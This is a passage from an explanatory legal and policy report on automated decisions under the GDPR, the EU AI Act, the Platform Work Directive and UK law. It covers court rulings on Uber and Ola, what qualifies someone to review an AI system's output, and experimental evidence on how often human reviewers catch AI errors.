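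Unlike the CJEU, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge the quality of a human review. It did so on 4 April 2023, in a group of cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

In one case, Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers from the UK and Portugal over alleged fraud, which amounts to dismissal for a driver who depends on the app. Uber argued that the software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees in a specialist team in Kraków investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers before deciding.

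The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. Later in 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber had not fully complied and owed €584,000 in penalties.

The Ola case was about access to information rather than dismissal. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile for each driver, and the drivers wanted to know how these affected their work. The appeal court held that they were entitled to meaningful information about the automated decisions involved. In a third case, it reached a similar conclusion about how Uber allocated rides and set fares.

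People who challenge a decision rarely know what happened inside the company, so the dismissal ruling helps them. Uber's description of a review team was not enough without evidence of what the reviewers knew and did. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU, but its reasoning fits the GDPR's general rule that an organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance.

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, which took place between 2018 and 2022 according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The French authority cooperated in the case, and CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of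 human intervention".

The regulator found no human involvement at all, so its decision is less useful than the Amsterdam judgment for working out how much is enough. It does show that enforcement can take years. A French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the fine came six years later. Hennis reports that Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

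### Asking for an explanation

A person usually needs to know how an organisation reached a decision before contesting it. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this phrase means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check worked and spent years trying to get a usable answer. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it, nor is a detailed account of every step. It may be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome. For the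 translator, a good explanation might be: "Two months without income lowered your score from 55 to 30, and 50 was the minimum for this loan."

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see.

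The Dutch data protection authority has drafted guidance on the right to explanation. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* describes two kinds of explanation. A general explanation, usually in a privacy statement, covers the logic, the types of data and their weight. A personal explanation, given on request, states which of the person's data the system used, the essential steps and how the data led to the result. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the purpose is to let people check the data and use their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

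If a competent officer genuinely reviewed the translator's application, the decision was not solely automated, so the translator loses the special right to human intervention and probably the right to an explanation of the logic, even if the officer was wrong. Other GDPR rights remain, including the rights to access personal data and to have inaccurate data corrected. These would help the unemployed worker whose former employer had not reported two months' pay, because the record is wrong. They help the translator less, because every transaction in the account is correct and the mistake is in how the system interprets them.

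### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers part of this gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, other than one for infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

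This right applies even when a human reviews the decision. If the credit officer had spent an hour on the file, the bank would still have to tell the translator how the score contributed to the decision and why it refused the loan. But Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a second review. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and EU or national law can restrict it.

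Article 86 arguably began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed high-risk duties. But it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and it would be odd to enforce it before the rules defining those systems apply. Applicants who want an explanation before December 2027 would be safer also basing their request on the GDPR.

### Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive

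People who work through apps such as Uber get stronger rights under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. The article covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. Workers can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority for the task. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

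The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing the system or stopping its use. Article 10 also requires a human being to make any initial decision to suspend or close an account.

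| Right | Does it apply if a person genuinely reviewed the case first? | What the affected person can obtain | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Generally not | Explanation of the logic, human intervention, a chance to contest | One month, or up to three for difficult requests |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated |
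| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Yes | Reasons, a contact person, review, correction or compensation | Two weeks for the reply to a review request |

Article 11 excludes people who count as "business users" under an EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has its own complaint procedure. Some self-employed drivers could count as business users, so their status may still decide which procedure they can use.

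Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It is not yet clear how many met the deadline. Some already had related rules. Spain's 2021 "rider law" gives workers' representatives information about algorithms that affect working conditions, but this collective right does not give a driver an individual review. Where a government is late, the driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot add a review procedure that national law lacks. In the meantime, the GDPR applies without national legislation.

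### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier to justify in its "Digital Omnibus" of November 2025, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would reword Article 22 to state when such decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For example, a bank could rely on the exception even if a loan officer could have made the decision.

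The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording might matter less than the group fears, since the three exceptions would remain. The change to "necessary" is more important, because the fact that a human could make the decision would no longer be a reason to doubt that the bank needs to automate.

An early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to remove the proposed changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, restored the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. According to its preamble, an organisation may still automate a decision that a human could make, but it should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

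That was a negotiating draft, and it may differ from the position the member states agreed on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the institutions could negotiate a final text (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In June, a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the new law takes effect.

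### The UK's version

The UK has already moved further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules, in force since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

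UK organisations can now take many significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the three EU exceptions. They still need a lawful basis for using the data, and strict limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. They must also tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

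For review to be meaningful, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, expects reviewers to take an active part, to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it against all the available input data and other relevant factors. These expectations, set out in AI guidance that predates the change in the law, closely resemble the EU guidelines. The ICO's interpretation does not bind the courts, and new regulations could displace parts of it.

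The legal consequences of failing the test differ more between France and Britain than the test itself does. If a bank in France refuses an application without meaningful human review, the refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, the refusal can usually stand if no sensitive data are involved and the bank offers the safeguards. A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that an officer reviewed every case. That could make banks more honest, but it puts more of the burden on applicants to notice mistakes and complain.

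### Thirty seconds with the translator's file

Suppose an outside agency gives the translator a score of 30 and the bank's software recommends refusal. The file contains bank statements and six invoices that clients paid late. The credit officer looks at the screen for thirty seconds and accepts the recommendation.

Neither EU nor UK law sets a minimum time for human review. Thirty seconds might be enough to see that an applicant is seventeen and cannot sign the contract, but it is not enough to compare six invoices with several months of transactions. This review fails the regulators' test because it leaves out relevant data, even if the officer has full authority and twenty years' experience.

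Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same position in a process can differ in whether they judge independently or through the system. An officer who had read the invoices before seeing the score would be a much better check than one who started from "refuse". Whether Article 22 applies depends on that difference, because a process can require a click that has no influence on the result.

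The bank would then need an exception. If it argued that automation was necessary for the contract, the translator could reply that the bank already employs someone to read loan applications. The Commission's proposal would remove this argument. The bank could instead try to prove that the review was real, but a log showing a click after thirty seconds would hurt its case. After the Amsterdam ruling, it should expect questions about what the officer knew and examined.

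If lenders refuse nearly everyone with a score of 30, the agency is itself making an automated decision under SCHUFA when it produces the score. One conscientious officer would not change that, because the Court looked at how lenders generally used the scores.

In Britain, the approval would probably fail the test as well, since the refusal rests almost entirely on profiling. The bank could still refuse the loan automatically, but it would have to let the translator contest the result.

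In either country, the translator should ask the bank for an explanation and for human intervention, and attach the invoices with their payment dates. The bank must then give the file to someone who can grant the loan and has time to read the file. Another thirty-second review on the same screen would not count as human intervention either.

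## Who is qualified to review?

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* page, requires reviewers to be "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not require a degree, a certificate or a set number of hours of training. What is necessary depends on the system and the decision. A loan officer may be qualified to review car loans but not loans to farmers, whose income arrives once a year.

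The wording rules out a second AI system as the reviewer, but not contractors. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the human in the loop should be. According to McClune, companies often appoint someone already on staff, and some now rehire laid-off senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If a credit officer pasted each file into a chatbot, the bank would likewise have a human reviewer in name only.

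### Competence, training, authority and support

The Act does not define any of the four elements. In the loan example, they could look like this:

| Element | An officer who has it | An officer who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can read a freelancer's accounts and tell late payment from lost income | Has only ever assessed people with salaries |
| Training | Has practised on cases this system got wrong | Has twenty years in lending, but received a login and a manual on the day the software arrived |
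| Authority | Can grant the loan against the recommendation | Can only ask a manager to reconsider |
| Support | Has the invoices on screen, time to read them and a colleague to ask | Has a score, an "accept" button and a queue |

Competence and training overlap, but the Act lists both, so an experienced loan officer still needs to learn the AI system. A newcomer who has a course certificate may still be unable to judge a loan. Strength in one element does not make up for the lack of another, because even the bank's best-trained officer cannot help the translator if that officer lacks the power to grant the loan.

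The bank should also be able to show whom it has assigned to review decisions. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, in which Sharma draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart. Sharma would rather see a named reviewer, a statement of what that person may decide, and a route for escalating problems. This is a consultant's advice and the Act does not prescribe the format, but a chart gives little indication of whether anyone could have overruled a particular refusal.

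### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs to know the field of the decision. A credit officer should see why six late-paid invoices matter, a doctor should notice that a dose is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, and a benefits handler should know that work in another EU country can count towards a claim. Without that knowledge, reviewers can confirm that the software read the data correctly but not that the result makes sense. In a guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), wants reviewers properly trained in the business process that the system supports, because they evaluate the output and make the final decision.

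Knowing a system's limits is separate from knowing the field it is used in. An excellent lender may not know that the software treats two months without income as a sign of unemployment. People can also badly misjudge a system's reliability. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft on human intervention cites a British study in which London police officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition by a factor of three, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Officers who believe that nearly every match is right have little reason to check each one carefully.

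Reviewers also need to know that they tend to over-rely on the system. In a 2023 experiment with mammograms, wrong AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate. A lack of expertise can make the problem worse, because people who feel unqualified to challenge a complex system may defer to it. The Dutch draft warns that this can lead people to ignore their own knowledge or observations. The credit officer might notice the invoices but ignore them, assuming that the software has already taken them into account.

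### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems in general, including those that are not high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". This means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

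The July 2026 amendment weakened this duty. According to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must consider what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The European Union explains in the preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

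Reviewers will face a higher standard than their colleagues. If the bank runs a sensible course and one officer learns nothing from it, the bank has probably still complied with Article 4. But it should not assign that officer to oversee a high-risk system, because Article 26(2) requires the people it assigns to have the necessary competence. Under the Act's preamble, this includes an adequate level of AI literacy. While the amendment was a provisional deal, the think tank interface similarly concluded that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to train the staff who operate them.

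The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, published before the amendment, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions for use might be ineffective and insufficient. It also said that organisations do not need a training certificate and can keep their own records of what they did, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

### Training followed by a test

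AESIA's guide goes further and recommends that everyone who works with a high-risk system learn how its design meets the Act's requirements, how to use its monitoring screens, and how the organisation manages its risks. Because these systems are critical, AESIA says people should then be evaluated to check that they have absorbed the training. In its insulin pump example, the organisation pays special attention to training when a new version of the system arrives.

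The guide also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment. In one example, the software suggests an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the mistake, mark it and enter the right range. This is a better test than a quiz about automation bias because it measures what the person does when a plausible recommendation is wrong. AESIA does not set a pass mark, and the guide is not binding. It is meant to help organisations until the harmonised standards are ready. One of those standards covers oversight, and its draft has its own clauses on reviewers' competence.

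The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for those institutions, suggests mandatory training before people start, exercises based on known failures, and a "competency matrix" listing the skills an institution seeks for each role. It also suggests periodically testing how staff decide without the system. Such tests can show whether a loan officer, for example, can still assess a loan without a score, which the officer must be able to do to correct a wrong one.

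### Authority in practice

A bank can give an officer the power to overrule the system but make that power very hard to use. In its draft guidance, the Dutch authority warns that an assessor with formal authority "may encounter obstacles in practice", which make the intervention less meaningful. The final guidance of July 2025 covers organisations in all sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert.

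Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The later checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks during review, but gives no figures. A bank could calculate its own limit. If a careful review of a recommended refusal takes twelve minutes, an officer working seven hours without a break can complete at most 35, and could meet a target of 80 only by skimming.

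Reviewers also need access to the whole file, but this can conflict with the EDPS checklist, which recommends hiding sensitive data they do not strictly need. For example, a loan officer should not normally see medical records, but a hospital stay might explain why a freelancer earned nothing for two months. One solution is to let the applicant decide whether to submit that evidence.

Managers can keep reviewers from using even an explicit power to decide. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers were allowed to change the result. According to the EDPS paper, local managers in some places discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The checklist therefore recommends writing the power to override into the reviewer's task description. A determined manager could still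 block changes, but the adviser could cite the task description in response.

Reviewers may also fear being punished for an override that turns out badly, and the safest choice for the loan officer's career is to agree with the system. If the officer grants the translator's loan and the translator defaults, the bank has a loss and a record of who ignored the recommendation. But if the officer wrongly confirms the refusal, the translator borrows elsewhere and the bank never learns that it lost a good customer.

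Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires companies such as Uber to provide enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people must have the competence, training and authority they need, including to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this job. That protection should not cover someone who restores a friend's account as a favour, because doing so is not part of the job.

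The AI Act does not give reviewers at banks, hospitals or benefits agencies equivalent protection from dismissal. It is reasonable to argue that an officer who risks dismissal for each override lacks the "necessary authority" required by Article 26(2), but no court has tested this argument. An employer that wants honest reviews would do better to put the protection in writing.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

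Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, bring together law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to define what makes an overseer effective. They start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose four conditions:

- **Access to the relevant facts:** the overseer can find out what matters about the system and the situation.
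- **Power to act:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer is in control of their own actions.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do what the role is for.

The credit officer who accepted the translator's loan refusal after thirty seconds had access to the facts and may have had the power to grant the loan. An officer at the end of a ten-hour shift could have both and still click through without taking anything in, which would be a failure of self-control. The EDPS paper adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning the operator can override the system when appropriate. This change draws attention to pressure from the employer, but agency overlaps with the power to act and covers fatigue less well.

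Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible for what happens and have fitting intentions. Someone who lacks the facts, the power or control over their own actions is not responsible in this sense. Organisations can use this as a test. If it would be unfair to blame the officer for a wrong refusal, the bank probably has not given the officer what oversight requires.

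Fitting intentions are the most debatable condition, and Article 26(2) does not mention them. A bored officer who only wants to keep the job might still catch every error if the bank checks the work and rewards accuracy. But knowledge and power achieve little if a reviewer has another goal. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from benefit recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. It also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

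Both cases suggest that employers shape much of what reviewers intend. A bank can learn little about a candidate's motives from an interview, but it can decide whether to tie reviewers' bonuses to the number of files they close. The condition is therefore more useful for setting targets than for choosing reviewers.

### Do qualifications help?

Face matching is a good task for studying expertise because researchers know whether two pictures show the same person, so they can count mistakes. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In further tests, they did no better than students or the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but neither years of experience nor training explained why.

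*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested a task closer to an AI reviewer's. Software searched a large database of passport photographs and listed possible matches, and participants decided whether the person they were looking for was on the list. They made mistakes in more than half the cases involving adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Facial examiners, specialists with much more training and experience, were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

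The examiners' result shows that some experts are better reviewers, but not that training made them better, since people with a talent for faces may be more likely to become examiners. Short courses seem to do little. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* that courses of an hour or half a day did not make novices more accurate, although 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on only some tests. A bank that judges its training by asking staff whether it helped could easily overestimate its effect.

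Lending depends more than face matching on knowledge that people can learn from rules and documents. But officers in both jobs get little feedback on their decisions. A passport officer rarely finds out about an impostor who got through, and a credit officer almost never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Without that feedback, an officer with twenty years of experience may have been repeating the same mistake the whole time.

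Training specifically against over-reliance has also had disappointing results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some final-year school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this. But the students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions, apparently because they had become more suspicious without getting better at telling which suggestions were correct.

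Results from school students who read a text are weak evidence of what professionals could learn from a proper course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Twenty hours of training therefore doesn't guarantee that doctors will reject bad advice, though the experiment can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done because it didn't include any.

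None of these experiments tested AESIA's proposal that professional reviewers practise on wrong outputs from the system they will use. This practice might work better than a lecture, especially if reviewers learn at once which errors they missed. On current evidence, employers have more reason to select reviewers by testing them than by seniority or course attendance.

### A sample job specification for a credit reviewer

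The bank in the example could use the specification below for an officer who reviews recommended refusals of consumer loans. The figures are illustrative. "From 2027" means from 2 December 2027, or later for a system that benefits from the AI Act's transitional rules.

| Specification | What is law | What is good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Can assess irregular income from accounts, invoices and bank statements | Necessary competence, from 2027 | Listing the skills and testing them before appointment |
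| Can explain what the score measures and for whom it is less reliable | Necessary competence and training, from 2027 | Training before the first live case and after each major update |
| Has a general understanding of AI and its risks | The bank must already support AI literacy, but need not guarantee a level | Keeping a record of the training |
| Has passed a test that includes wrong recommendations | Not required | Using realistic cases in a test environment and repeating the test |
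| Has a finance degree or an AI certificate | Not required | Optional, and no substitute for the test |
| Can grant a loan of up to €25,000 against the recommendation | Necessary authority, from 2027; already needed if the bank relies on the review to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR | Stating the power in the job description and requiring no extra approval |
| Sees the whole loan file and can consult a senior lender | Necessary support, from 2027; regulators already expect a review of all relevant data under the GDPR | Naming the colleague to consult |
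| Reviews no more than 30 recommended refusals a day | No figure in law, but the support must be sufficient from 2027 | Setting the limit by timing careful reviews |
| Faces no penalty for an override made in good faith | Explicit protection for overseers at digital labour platforms, but not at banks | Putting the protection in the employment contract |
| Receives no bonus for speed or for agreeing with the system | Not required | Rewarding accurate decisions, including justified overrides |
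| Decides some cases each quarter without seeing the score | Not required | Comparing the results with those of other reviewers |

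## How often do reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

In experiments, reviewers have caught between about a fifth and two-thirds of a system's wrong outputs, depending on the task and their expertise. Reviewers also overrule correct outputs, so a high catch rate does not guarantee better decisions. Whether review helps depends on how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, how often they overrule correct ones, and how often the system is wrong.

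### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the system's error rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that they replace with wrong results. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after review are those that reviewers miss plus those that they add. If e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change, then review reduces errors only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f.

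Suppose a bank's software processes 10,000 loan applications. The credit officers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct outputs.

| | Software wrong in 2% of cases | Software wrong in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 200 | 1,500 |
| Wrong outputs that officers correct | 120 | 900 |
| Correct outputs that officers spoil | 490 | 425 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 570 (5.7%) | 1,025 (about 10.3%) |

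The same officers nearly triple the better system's errors but remove almost a third of the worse system's. Their review leaves the error rate unchanged when the software is wrong in about 7.7% of cases. With the better system, even officers who corrected every error could wrongly change only about 2% of the correct outputs before increasing the total number of errors.

The formula assumes that every case has a right answer and that officers look at every case. If they see only borderline applications, the relevant error rate is the one for those applications, which could be 15% even if the software is wrong in only 2% of all cases. The least realistic assumption is that the three rates are independent. Officers who become more suspicious of the software will probably overrule more of its correct outputs as well as its wrong ones. Officers may also check less carefully when they rarely find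 errors.

### When a wrongful refusal costs more

An error count gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a wrongful grant. For a subsistence benefit, most people would consider the refusal worse, because it can leave someone without rent money, whereas the agency may be able to recover money it granted wrongly.

Suppose a benefits agency reviews 10,000 recommended refusals, of which 2% are wrong, and its case handlers have the same catch rate and false override rate as the bank's officers. If a wrongful grant does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does five, the 200 wrongful refusals would do 1,000 units of harm without review. With review, 80 wrongful refusals remain and the handlers add 490 wrongful grants, for a total of 890 units. Review therefore reduces the harm, even though it raises the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 570. At these rates, it does so whenever a wrongful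 refusal is at least 4.1 times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

For recommended grants, the weighting counts against review, because a handler who wrongly overrules a grant takes money from someone entitled to it. Review would reduce harm only if more than 29% of the recommended grants were wrong. An agency with these figures should check refusals and let most grants through. It cannot determine by experiment whether five is the right weight, because that is a moral and political judgement.

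### Radiologists and a fictitious AI system

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

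RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes a study of 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced readers, the last with more than 15 years' experience on average. When the AI suggested the wrong category, the inexperienced readers chose the correct one 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups were correct about 80% of the time.

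With these averages, the formula gives final error rates of 38% for the inexperienced readers, 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the five very experienced. The system alone was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, so only the very experienced readers would have improved on it, and only slightly, even though its error rate was far above the bank's break-even point.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the wrong advice. All the radiologists saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misclassified without them. They also disagreed with the reference category in about a fifth of cases even when the screen showed the right answer, which suggests that the boundaries between categories are hard to judge. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions were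 wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

### Knee scans, where review worked

Clinicians did much better in an experiment that researchers at Peking University Third Hospital published in the same year. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. They went through the whole set twice, once with a real AI system and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. The system showed a diagnosis and a confidence level, and the researchers warned them beforehand not to rely completely on the system.

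The system was wrong in about 9% of the readings. The clinicians, who could see its output, still gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of those cases. They gave a wrong diagnosis in fewer than 1% of the cases where the system was right.

| Experiment and reviewers | System's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
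| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% | 36% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |
| Knee MRI, all 40 clinicians | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 3.6% |

The clinicians were wrong in 12.8% of readings when working alone, so they and the system did better together than either did separately. Most of this improvement depended on the clinicians' very low false override rate. At the bank officers' rate of 5%, the error rate after review would have been about 7.5%.

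When the system was wrong about a scan that a clinician had diagnosed correctly alone, the clinician switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. These switches accounted for 132 of the 290 errors that remained. Sports medicine specialists made an average of 1.6 such switches each over the 200 scans, and clinicians without that training made 4.5. But those without the training also gained the most from the system, which raised their accuracy from 79% to 95.5%.

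The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the task itself is a plausible one. A clinician who doubts the system can often see whether a ligament is torn by looking at it again, but a second look at a mammogram may not settle which of two neighbouring categories is correct. The Beijing team also had a stake in the system, since two members worked for an AI company and three had a patent on the model.

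### Missed findings and false alarms

An AI system can flag something harmless or miss something dangerous, and reviewers may not catch both kinds of mistake equally well. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have assumed that nothing was there if the AI had not marked it. A credit officer might make the same assumption about an application that fraud software has not flagged.

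Expertise strongly protected readers against an AI's false alarms in a 2025 experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless quirks of anatomy. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, so the result for experts is encouraging but not conclusive.

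### Risk scores and double-counting

A reviewer has less to check in a prediction about a person's future than in a scan. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people in the United States through an online work platform in 2018. Each participant saw profiles of 25 real criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The researchers already knew what had happened to these defendants and paid participants more for accurate estimates. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score.

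The score helped, but participants would have done better by copying it. Of the defendants who went on to commit no violation, participants without the score wrongly rated 17.7% as likely to commit one. Participants with the score wrongly rated 14.8% that way, and the score alone wrongly rated 10.1%. The score was only about as accurate as tools used in American courts. Participants departed from it in 59% of their estimates, and on the whole those departures made the estimates worse. Only 24% of the people who saw the score outperformed it.

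Departures from the score also put black defendants at a disadvantage. Participants' risk estimates were higher than the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Green and Chen found no sign that participants did this directly because of race. Participants reacted to previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the black defendants. The score already reflected such facts, so participants in effect counted them twice.

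Any reviewer can make this mistake. A credit officer who sees that the translator had two months without income may feel justified in refusing, even though those two months are why the score is low.

Participants were also bad at knowing when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they saw, and the people most confident in their own estimates did worst. Participants were members of the public, not judges, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about courts. But legal training alone seems unlikely to enable a judge to identify which scores are wrong.

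### Professionals and discriminatory advice

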